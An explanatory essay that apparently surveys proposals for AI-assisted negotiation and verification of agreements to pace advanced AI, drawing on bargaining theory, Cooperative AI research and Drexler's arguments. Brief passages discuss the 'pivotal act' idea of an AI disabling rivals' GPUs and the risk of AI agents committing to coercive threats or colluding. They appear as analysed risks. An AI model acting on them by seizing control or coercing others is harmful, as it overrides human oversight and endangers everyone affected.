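# Proposals to use AI tools to help states and AI companies reach agreements on advanced AI

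## What the tools are meant to do, and why mutually beneficial agreements fail

Coordination tools are AI systems that help separate parties find, make or keep an agreement. Several groups of writers on AI safety have proposed using them for agreements among states and AI companies about how fast to develop advanced AI and under what safeguards, which are unusually hard to reach. They propose limited jobs for the tools, such as searching a very large number of possible deals for the few that every side would accept, handling secrets that the parties will not show each other, or checking whether everyone is keeping to the terms. Which of these jobs is worth doing depends on why the agreements do not already exist, and the writers disagree about that.

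The proposals respond to the worry that a developer or country that slows down alone may lose its place to one that does not. If they all reason this way, they all move faster than any of them would choose to if the others slowed down too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and each country as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, which they believe the world lacks.

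Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that his company, Anthropic, give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Amodei thinks the most feasible international deal is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks testing models before release would be harder to agree on, a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves harder still, and a general pause hardest.

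### Acting alone, or helping the parties agree

An older proposal for dealing with the race requires no agreement. The first developer to build a powerful and controllable AI would use it to stop everyone else. AI safety writers call this a pivotal act, meaning a single action by one actor that is large enough to move the world off a dangerous course. The best-known example, which Critch (2022) quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which companies train AI models. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment. He argues that nothing milder would work, because he thinks an AI weak enough to be safe is also too weak to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one.

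Critch had already argued, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), that merely planning such an act does harm. A laboratory that means to shut down its rivals by force must hire people willing to do it. Because staff move between companies, the rivals find out, and they then have reason to fear for their property and to rush to build advanced AI first. Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that the world needs a large change of course, but argued that many states and companies could bring it about piece by piece. His example was a worldwide defence against runaway AI, combining much better computer security with devices that could disable hardware, which different institutions would build and install in their own jurisdictions. Yudkowsky replied that the scheme sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let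 anyone monitor their computers.

Coordination tools belong on Critch's side of this dispute. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, hopes in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that automated negotiation and verification would help laboratories and nations find alternatives to racing. The AI performs a bounded task rather than overpowering anyone, and any force the agreement has comes from the governments and companies that sign it, so a fairly modest AI system might matter a good deal. Forethought also sees a practical advantage in building tools, since a group can usually speed up work on a helpful tool without asking anyone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology more often requires consensus. But such a tool is useful only if there is some deal that the parties would accept once a particular obstacle was removed, and it leaves open Yudkowsky's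 question about those who refuse.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The AI companies see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", according to Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other. Let cooperating mean slowing down and defecting mean racing, and score the outcomes from 0 to 3, with A's score first:

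| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by slowing. Non-binding promises do not help, because each player gains by breaking its own. A conditional commitment would help. This is a binding promise to slow down if and only if the other side does. Once A has made one, B can get only 2 by slowing or 1 by racing, so it slows.

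The problem changes if racing against a slower rival brings a payoff of only 1.5, perhaps because a lead in an unsafe technology is not worth much. Each side then prefers to slow down if the other does, and needs only confidence that the other will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubts that a small number of states would have much trouble reaching the good outcome if this were their only problem.

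Martin writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. That description fits both a stag hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma. A tool that reliably shows each company what the other is doing is enough for them to cooperate in a stag hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma there must also be a penalty for detected cheating.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a looser arrangement in which one company stops its capability research alone and resumes if the others do not follow. He also warns that a company's promise to pause if others pause is not simply easier to obtain than a plain pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals will do, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

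The usual remedy for a Prisoner's Dilemma is repetition, since players who will meet again can punish a defection next time. Fearon describes a case where this fails. Two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers peace to an open gunfight. The prospect of future dealings doesn't keep them honest, because the one who trusts at the wrong moment is killed and can't punish the other. AI developers who believe they could never regain a lost lead are in a similar position.

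### The bargaining range

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side has two choices and cannot bargain. Real negotiators can propose many different terms, and Fearon built his account of war around that fact. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so he asks why they don't agree in advance to roughly the division a fight would produce and keep what it would have destroyed.

In a simple example, A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, so it will accept any split that gives it more than 50. B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so it will accept any split that leaves A less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting, and these splits make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are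 *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

An unrestrained AI race is loosely comparable to the fight, with the risk of disaster as its main cost. The range of possible agreements depends on the costs as the parties see them. If A is convinced that racing is safe and counts its own cost as zero, it will accept nothing less than 60, which eliminates half of the range before talks begin.

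Where the range lies also matters. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place. If so, terms that freeze today's ranking fall outside the range, however well they are drafted. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In the model, this threat makes having no deal worse for China.

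The result assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side is risk-seeking, and that the parties can divide the prize finely enough. The third assumption looks doubtful for something like a throne. Fearon answers that states can add money or link one issue to another, and that they can take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done over construction contracts. Powell (2006) treats indivisible prizes as a form of commitment problem. For example, two claimants could toss a suitably weighted coin for the crown, but the loser might then fight anyway.

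### Private information

If A instead believes its chance of winning is 0.9, it expects 90 − 10 = 80 from a fight and demands at least that. B still puts A's chance at 0.6 and will concede no more than 70. No split satisfies both, even though the true odds and costs have not changed. With these costs, the range of acceptable splits disappears once A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's by 0.2 or more.

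Fearon tries to explain why the parties' estimates differ at all. Two rational parties with the same evidence should arrive at the same estimate. If they differ, each must know something the other does not, and both would gain by sharing what they know. Fearon argues that they fail to do so because of private information, meaning what a party knows about its own strength, costs or aims and has reason to hide or misstate.

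A variation on the example shows how this can lead to a fight. B knows what fighting would cost it, but A does not. A thinks there is a 25% chance that the cost is 10 and a 75% chance that it is 30. A makes a single demand, which B must accept or fight over. If A asks for 70, B accepts in either case. If A asks for 90, B accepts only if its cost is 30, because fighting would then bring it 40 − 30 = 10, the same as the deal. Asking for 90 therefore gives A a 75% chance of getting 90 and a 25% chance of a fight worth 50, an average of 80. So A asks for 90, and runs a 25% risk of a fight that leaves both worse off than a deal they could have had.

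B could tell A that its cost is 10, but a B whose cost was 30 would say the same thing, because a successful bluff would let it keep 30 instead of 10. Fearon proves that when B sacrifices nothing by making such a claim, A makes the same demand whatever B says, at least if A does not choose its demands at random, and the risk of war does not change. A signal becomes informative when sending it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not make. Mobilising troops is an example, but it creates its own danger of war.

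His historical cases illustrate two reasons why information stays private. In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them this, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced its chances of winning.

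An AI tool that can examine a secret without exposing it might help a party in Japan's position, which would gladly prove its strength if it could do so safely. It would help much less with a bluff about how much a party is willing to suffer, since there may be no document or machine to inspect. Rivals also have reason to doubt proposals to slow AI development. A leading country would want its pursuers to slow down whether or not its safety fears were sincere, so a rival can learn little from the proposal alone. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the American companies' idea a "Cold War tactic". Even an honest go-between faces limits here, which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem states precisely.

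Secrets may explain only some disagreements about strength. If they were the usual cause, leaders should become less confident of winning whenever an opponent stands firm, because firmness suggests hidden strength. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. Leaders may disagree more often because they misjudge a complicated situation than because of secrets. If so, better forecasting might do more good than better secrecy.

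### Commitment problems

Two sides that know everything about each other can still fail to agree if one of them cannot credibly promise to keep a deal that it will later gain by breaking. This is called a commitment problem. Agreements between states generally face this problem because no court or police force can make states keep them.

An expected shift in power is the clearest case. Suppose the prize now yields 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a fight takes all the remaining years. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year, and both sides know it will be 0.9 from next year on. Fighting still has a one-time cost of 10 for each side. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. A deal that gave B 40 a year would give it 400 in total and A 600. Both would prefer this to fighting now.

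But a year later, A will have a 0.9 chance of winning and can reopen the terms. Fighting will then be worth only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 to B over the remaining nine years, so A will push B down to about 80, and B can foresee this. Even if A hands over the whole of the first year's 100 before the shift, B gets only about 180 in all. B expects 390 from fighting now, so it fights. A also loses, since it expects 590 from the fight and would have had 600 from the deal, so it would bind itself to the original terms if it could.

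Fearon gives the general condition for an endless series of periods, with the prize worth 1 in each. If A's chance of winning a war rises from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, and both sides value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, B attacks when δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)². Roughly, B fights when its expected decline is large compared with its losses from fighting. B may do so even if it does not expect A to attack later, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once A is stronger. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about growing Russian power, though Fearon thinks it made them more willing to risk war and did not cause the war by itself.

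A milder form of the problem arises when attacking first gives an advantage. In the earlier example with a single prize of 100, suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does. A will now refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 60, and B will concede at most 60. The range of divisions both would accept has shrunk to a single point, and any larger first-mover advantage would eliminate it.

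Agreements about AI look exposed to both problems. Chips and model capabilities are sources of power as well as things to bargain over, so a concession today can weaken a party in every later round. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to Stalin in 1939 largely because its leaders did not trust him to stop there. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, a small lead might also quickly become a large one. Huamani and Chan quote Amodei's argument for a speed limit, which is that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. It is sensible to look for deals that shift the balance of power only slightly, because they leave each party with less to gain by breaking them.

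The obvious remedy for a commitment problem is an outside enforcer. A rising power can also give away some of its new strength so that others need not fear it. European states once did this through "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some as well.

### Transaction costs

The discussion so far has assumed that bargaining is free. In practice, parties face transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, negotiating terms and enforcing a deal. In the first example, a split of 60 to 40 leaves each side 10 better off than fighting. If reaching and policing that split costs each side more than 10, they will not make the deal, even with full information and complete trust. Transaction costs also rise with the number of parties, since twenty negotiators have 190 relationships to manage, compared with one for two negotiators. Forethought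 notes that negotiations often miss the best outcome when time is short, when many parties take part, or when they cannot exchange information openly. Writers who start from the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely and at no cost reach an efficient outcome, attribute most failures to agree to transaction costs.

### Leaders with other interests, and options nobody considers

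The argument so far treats a state or a company as a single rational person. Fearon does so deliberately, though he grants that leaders often enjoy the benefits of war and leave the costs to soldiers and citizens. In the numerical example, if A's leader bears none of the cost of fighting, he holds out for 60 even though his country would settle for 50. If B's leader bears none of the cost either, 60 is the only deal both leaders would accept. If either leader then also gains privately from fighting, no deal is acceptable to both, even though both countries would still be better off with one.

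In companies, too, an executive's pay or place in history may depend on being first, even if the company would do as well in a slower race. Investors also push companies to be first. Martin observed in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week their leaders called for restraint. Better bargaining does not help if the other negotiator does not want the deal. At most, a tool might show voters or shareholders what their leaders are turning down.

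The remaining obstacle is that a party may never consider an option open to it. Fearon's rational states know that a bargaining range exists and look for it, but real states may not. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon remarks that it doubtless occurred to nobody to let the two candidates alternate. He adds that alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable domestically. When nobody has proposed a deal, an outsider cannot tell whether nobody thought of it or everybody who did knew it was hopeless.

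A bottleneck is the obstacle whose removal would let an agreement happen that does not happen now. Several obstacles can be present together, and then clearing away one of them may change nothing. The candidates give five questions to put to each proposal:

1. Is some party hiding what it knows about its strength, costs or aims, and does it hide this because disclosure is dangerous or because a bluff pays?
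2. Would some party gain by breaking the deal later, and what would happen to it if it did?
3. Do the parties already want a deal and trust one another enough to make it, but find it too slow or expensive to work out?
4. Have the people who could agree to the deal ever seriously considered it?
5. Do those people want what their country or company would gain from it?

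## Cooperative AI research: missing information and missing commitment

Private information and commitment problems, Fearon's two main explanations for war, are also the central obstacles to cooperation studied in a research programme called Cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defined the programme as AI research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and his co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind. They thought AI researchers had neglected the subject. The field's most famous game-playing systems had mastered chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate.

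Pure conflict is rare outside such games. Most real dealings are mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. There are 144 different games in which two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, and in the vast majority of them the players share some interest. Adding a third player makes pure conflict even rarer, because two of the three can usually gain by working together, if only against the third.

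Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that cooperation depends on, which are understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They expect AI to strengthen all four.

### Understanding and communication

Understanding, in their sense, is the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions and what other parties will do, which often requires knowing what the others want. Suppose two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does, but would like company. Row would enjoy either problem if they worked on it together, but does not know Column's tastes. Row scores 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if left alone with D, and −0.1 if left alone with C. If Row thinks Column will choose D with probability *q*, Row's expected score is 1 − 1.1*q* for choosing C and *q* for choosing D. When *q* is above about 0.48, Row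 chooses D while Column chooses C, so they work apart. Telling Row that Column prefers C would fix this, because Row would then choose C too.

AI advisers might help by forecasting a policy's effects, or by learning people's preferences from their choices. But better understanding does not always lead to more cooperation. If two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times, and both reason far enough ahead, each expects the other to defect in the tenth round. Cooperating in the ninth round then cannot secure cooperation in the tenth, so both defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Players who reason less deeply may cooperate for most of the game. Dafoe and colleagues also think that reaching a cooperative arrangement takes more understanding than keeping one, because the parties have not yet experienced the arrangement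 and must imagine it together.

Communication lets the parties share what they know and intend. In a stag hunt, where each side wants to slow down if the other will, it can be enough for one side to announce that it will slow down. If the other side believes the announcement, it will slow down too, which leaves the first side no reason to go back on its word. Communication may still fail because the parties lack a common language or because messages are slow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, which is why Washington and Moscow later installed a hotline.

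Conflicting interests make communication harder, since each side has reason to mislead the other and to doubt what it hears. Researchers can sometimes design rules that make honesty in each side's interest, and AI might find such rules for negotiations that are too complicated to analyse by hand. Another approach is to use cryptography for structured transparency, which means revealing only the agreed facts, and only to the agreed people. For example, hospitals could let a research team calculate results from thousands of patients' records without letting anyone on the team read them.

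### Why information cannot end a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

All of these tools give the parties better information, but this makes no difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because neither party is missing information that would change its choice. In the game from the previous section, A does better by racing whatever B does. Even if a perfect tool showed A what B's costs and plans were, and what B would choose, before A had to move, A would still race. B would do the same with a tool of its own.

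An unconditional promise does not help either. If A commits to slowing down whatever B does, B can race and get a payoff of 3. A conditional commitment works because it prevents B from racing while A slows down.

To keep such a promise, though, A must find out what B has done. A conditional commitment to slow AI development therefore needs some way of checking on the other side, so a tool for checking can help solve the dilemma even though it could not do so by itself. Dafoe and colleagues note that information and commitment problems are often entangled in practice, and that solving one can sometimes substitute for solving the other.

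### Kinds of commitment, and what makes them hold

A commitment is unilateral if one party can make it alone, and multilateral if several parties must consent before it takes effect, as with a legal contract. Either kind may be unconditional or may depend on what others do. Unilateral, unconditional commitments are the easiest to make. Examples include a large firm's decision to adopt a technical standard and Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators regardless of what his rivals did.

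A unilateral promise that depends on others is more powerful but harder to construct, because the party must bind itself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. For example, under a compact among US states, each member promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once enough other states have made the same promise. The separate promises then amount to a joint one. AI companies could copy this by each accepting a speed limit that takes effect when enough rivals have accepted it. However, anyone can read a state's election law and count its electoral votes, while a company's rate of progress is much harder to observe, which is the ambiguity Irving warned about.

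Some commitments hold because breaking them brings a penalty, and others because the party has destroyed its alternatives, like an invading army that burns its boats. Dafoe and colleagues discuss four devices that rely on wider social arrangements:

- **Reputation.** A party's good name serves as collateral, and AI could help to verify identities and record who has kept past bargains.
- **Delegation.** The parties hand their decisions to someone they all trust, or to a central authority.
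- **Contracts.** These usually need a court behind them. "Smart contracts", which are programs that carry out agreed terms automatically, might do without one.
- **Hardware.** Tamper-proof recordings from a self-driving car's sensors, for instance, could show what happened in a crash.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several such arrangements on AI agents. Six language models, most of them released in 2025, played four games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used in the previous section. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. In the trials of delegation and contracts, the models proposed the terms and then voted on them.

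Both arrangements can solve the dilemma. Suppose a contract requires a player who races alone to pay the other 2. The lone racer then gets 1 instead of 3 and the player who slowed down gets 2 instead of 0, so slowing down is better whatever the other side does. Any payment above 1 has this effect. Under delegation, a mediator announces in advance that it will slow down for both players if both hand over their decisions, but will race on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating never leaves a player worse off than racing, and if both delegate, each gets 2.

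The results below are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which high-scoring models gradually replace low-scoring ones.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with records of partners' partners | 0.23 | not applicable |
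| Reputation, with partners' own records only | 0.32 | not applicable |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Delegation to a mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selfish agents can evidently make good use of a commitment device. More information did not reliably help, since the models cooperated less when they saw fuller records of one another's past actions. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every arrangement, so a good device does not guarantee a good outcome. The larger limitation for agreements between states is that the experimenters enforced every contract with certainty. Repeated play was the most successful arrangement that needed no enforcer, but a decisive lead in AI would undermine it.

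### Institutions

Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that govern how parties deal with each other. They matter most when the existing game has no good outcome that self-interested players would stick to, because they can change the game. Trade negotiations under the World Trade Organization do this by linking many separate bargains, so that a country that cheats on one puts the others at risk. Dafoe and colleagues cite Fearon's later conjecture that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

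One proposal is for people to specify what an institution should achieve and have an AI system search for rules that achieve it. Researchers have already used machine learning to design auctions in this way. The resulting rules may work better than anything a person would write, but may also be too complicated for anyone to understand. People may trust ordinary voting partly because it is simple. States would also have to agree to set up a new institution and then obey it, so the same commitment problem can arise again.

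### Agents that cooperate, and tools that help people

Cooperative AI research aims both to build AI agents that cooperate with each other, such as self-driving cars that let one another merge, and to build tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software. Success at the first aim is weak evidence of success at the second, because two software agents may reach a deal in every trial without making it easier for the governments that own them to trust each other.

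The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research in the field, has a funding area for the second aim. According to its *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation*, a project qualifies only if the AI system directly addresses the "mixed-motive dynamics of the problem". This excludes most uses of machine learning, including text summarisers, image analysis and most chatbots. The problem must also be important, such as climate change, armed conflict or large-scale democratic decision-making. The foundation likes applicants to compare their results with what people achieve unaided.

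Excluding summarisers makes sense if conflicting interests are the main obstacle to agreement. A summariser can shorten a negotiation, but it doesn't give either side a reason to tell the truth or keep its word. Someone who thinks agreements fail mainly because negotiating is slow and expensive would have good reason to fund one.

This area has produced little so far. By July 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation had described 17 grants and had four more to announce. Most of the 17 concern AI agents dealing with each other, including $500,000 for the Carnegie Mellon laboratory that later helped to produce *CoopEval*. Only one, Finale Doshi-Velez's project at Harvard, is plainly a tool for human negotiators. The Foundation gave it $213,707 to develop AI support for negotiations in humanitarian crises, where many parties form and re-form coalitions over several rounds. Language models extract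 key information from case files, while a second system learns strategies for building coalitions. The team plans to test the method on lay people in invented scenarios and on working frontline negotiators. The project runs until 2027, and the Foundation had listed no results. A second Harvard project, which received $233,264, is fairly close to being a tool for human negotiators. It studies how to combine the preferences of a whole group into one policy for an AI system to follow.

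The largest recent sum, announced in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), is for four priority areas that all concern the safety of large populations of interacting AI agents. Work on tools for people continued mostly as discussion. The Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports that Nisarg Shah of the University of Toronto described using language models to write new proposals that bridge groups with conflicting preferences, instead of choosing from a fixed list. The Foundation also co-hosted a workshop in Seoul on AI for democratic decisions, which *Supercooperation* (2026) describes.

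### Commitment as a danger

Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk applied the same theory to advanced AI in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation. Following Powell, Clifton discounts indivisible prizes as a separate cause of war. The remaining causes are private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments.

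One of the agenda's examples involves both missing information and missing commitment. Two countries, A and B, dispute a territory that they cannot divide, but they trust the same war simulator, which predicts that A would win 60% of the time. With the stakes and costs of the earlier example, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. They could instead run the simulator once and give the territory to whoever wins that run, which is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. If both sides provide truthful information about their forces, the simulator resolves their disagreement about the odds, but it cannot make the loser hand over the territory. If A lost the simulated war, it would get nothing by complying and could still expect 50 from a real one.

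AI agents might be able to make commitments that people cannot, because one agent can inspect another's program. In theory, two programs can cooperate even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, if each cooperates only when the other's code is identical to its own. Neither player can then swap in a program that defects without the other detecting it. Clifton treats this as an idealised form of mutual auditing and compares it with the Treaty on Open Skies, under which states let one another fly over their territory to observe military activity.

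The same ability can also be dangerous. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have reason to do it first. If both do it, they crash. Clifton worries that AI systems or their operators will rush to commit to threats in the same way. Transparency might help, since a country that watches its rival closely may notice a doomsday device under construction. But transparency also gives the rival more reason to build one, because a threat works only if the other side knows about it.

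This worry had become more prominent in the field by 2025. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues, including Clifton, describe the ability to make credible commitments as "dual-use". The research directions they propose include limiting how strongly AI agents can commit themselves, keeping humans involved, and finding ways to monitor agreements without invading privacy. Dafoe's group had already warned that skills for cooperation can also be used for coercion and collusion.

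Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors, of which information and commitment are only two. The other five include selection pressures that favour undesirable agents, and feedback loops such as those in the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. They still think AI could help resolve conflicts by searching more possible solutions, monitoring agreements or mediating. But the selfish incentives behind a conflict also encourage each side to use AI to get ahead of the other. A company that can buy a better AI negotiator may use it to win a larger share of the existing bargaining range, without making agreement more likely.

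### Leaders who do not want the joint gain

The programme is based on the assumption that rational parties who could gain from cooperating fail to do so because they lack information or cannot make binding commitments, and that engineers can provide the missing information or means of commitment. Dafoe and colleagues take the parties' fundamental preferences as given. When a party is a state or a company, this leaves open whose preferences count.

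Suppose the chief executives of A and B each gain 1.5 personally from being in a race, through pay or fame, on top of what their companies receive. Each executive then gets 2.5 if both companies race and 2 if both slow down, although both companies would still do better by slowing down. Better information would only confirm that neither executive wants the deal. A conditional commitment from A does not help, because B's executive prefers 2.5 to 2 and races anyway. The same is true for any private gain above 1. If only B's executive had such a gain, A could in principle compensate him, because A would gain 1 from a mutual slowdown and B's executive would lose 0.5. When both executives have it, neither has a reason to compensate the other.

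Preparing for pandemics, which Dafoe and colleagues use as an example of a global cooperation problem, could fail in a similar way. Governments need to report outbreaks promptly. A tool that shares medical data confidentially would help a government that fears revealing too much about its health system, but not one whose health minister expects to lose office as soon as anyone learns of the outbreak.

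In the programme's terms, these are "vertical" problems, between a principal and the agent meant to serve it, while Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems between principals. Its founders thought of vertical problems as arising between people and machines, and left them largely to AI alignment research. Clifton concedes that the operators of AI systems may not behave like the rational agents of game theory, and proposes studying how people actually bargain. That would help with leaders who reason badly, but an executive who gains from racing may be reasoning well. Institutions could change what he wants, for instance if shareholders tied his pay to safety, but the shareholders would have to want that and be able to impose it.

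Outsiders cannot easily tell how many leaders are in this position. Several heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026, but an executive who preferred to race could have done the same, expecting that no deal would follow. A binding offer to slow down if rivals do would be better evidence, because an executive who preferred to race would be reluctant to make an offer that rivals might accept.

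## Drexler's argument: rivals do not see the cooperative option

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks rival states do not try to negotiate an outcome that would leave them both secure and rich because they do not believe one is possible. He expects advanced AI to make such an outcome possible, and wants governments to understand this before they have to choose. Cooperative AI researchers study a later problem, in which parties could gain from a deal but lack the information or the binding promises to reach it.

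Drexler made this argument in a 2018 talk, "Paretotopian Goal Alignment", at an effective altruism conference in London. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler calls outcomes in which every party gains a great deal "Paretotopia". He said that serious policy circles could not yet discuss such outcomes, because the technologies that officials found credible did not overlap with those that physics and engineering made realistic. He proposed discussing less extreme technologies that raise the same issues, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the solar system, and somewhat better defences instead of perfect ones.

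In essays for his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, Drexler has since turned this into a strategy for great powers in an AI race. He argues that the possible gains are so large that a fair share is nearly as good as a dominant one. He also expects AI to make defence and verification feasible, and thinks uncertainty about the race makes it dangerous for everyone in it.

### A fair share of a much larger total

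Two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources have opposed interests, because one can gain only what the other loses. In the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, named after the talk, Drexler (2024) asks how their incentives change when the stock is about to grow. He measures value on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as a rise from $100 million to $200 million. He compares growth of 50% with growth by a factor of 1,000.

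Drexler makes the comparison with diagrams, but a calculation can illustrate it. Suppose A and B start with half a unit each and count their gains in doublings. If the total grows to 1.5 units and A takes half, A has 1.5 times what it started with, a gain of log<sub>2</sub> 1.5 = 0.58 doublings. If A grabs 90%, it has 2.7 times what it started with, a gain of 1.43. Assume that if A tries to grab 90% and fails, the growth never happens and A keeps its original half unit, a gain of zero. Trying to grab 90% then has the higher expected gain only if A's chance of success is above 41% (0.58 / 1.43).

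| | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain from a half share | 0.58 | 9.97 |
| A's gain from a 90% share | 1.43 | 10.81 |
| Extra gain from grabbing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B's gain if A takes 90% | −1.74 | 7.64 |
| Chance of success above which grabbing pays | 41% | 92% |

Grabbing 90% of the total instead of 50% gives A 1.8 times as much, or 0.85 extra doublings, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. But with a total of 1,000, A risks almost ten doublings to gain less than one. B also has less to fear with that total, because the remaining 10% would still make B 200 times richer than before. With a total of 1.5, it would make B poorer.

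The result depends on what a failed grab destroys. Suppose the growth happens whatever the parties do, and if A fails, B gets 90% and A gets 10%. A should then grab only if its chance of success is above 73%, however large the total is. Abundance makes A more cautious only if a fight over shares could destroy the abundance. Drexler thinks it could, and gives global destruction as an example of what conflict might lead to.

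Drexler also notes that the logarithmic scale is imperfect because it treats a doubling of income as equally valuable at any level. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million. This helps his case, because it makes the extra 0.85 look smaller to the parties today.

However, the parties must see the whole expansion as a single decision, which Drexler says is important to the argument. About 17 successive increases of 50% produce a thousandfold increase. Leaders who look only one step ahead would face the left-hand column of the table each time, and would find grabbing attractive at much lower odds of success. Economies have usually grown by a few percent a year, so leaders have had little reason to plan for anything else. This is why Drexler puts so much weight on what decision-makers expect.

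### Status, and power over others

The model assumes that each party cares only about its own wealth. Drexler grants that people also care about their rank, and that this limits how far abundance can align their goals. He replies that everyone can become rich while keeping the same relative position. In the 2018 talk he imagined billionaires building starships while the poorest people had only orbital spacecraft, and added that he was serious. That might satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but it would not satisfy two states that both want to be first. Goldstein and Salib raise this problem when they argue that China will not accept permanent second place.

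Drexler concedes more about power over others, which he says "remains problematic". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes this motive in a model of the AI race. Each state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is greater than zero. A state that pauses alone therefore becomes less secure if its rival continues.

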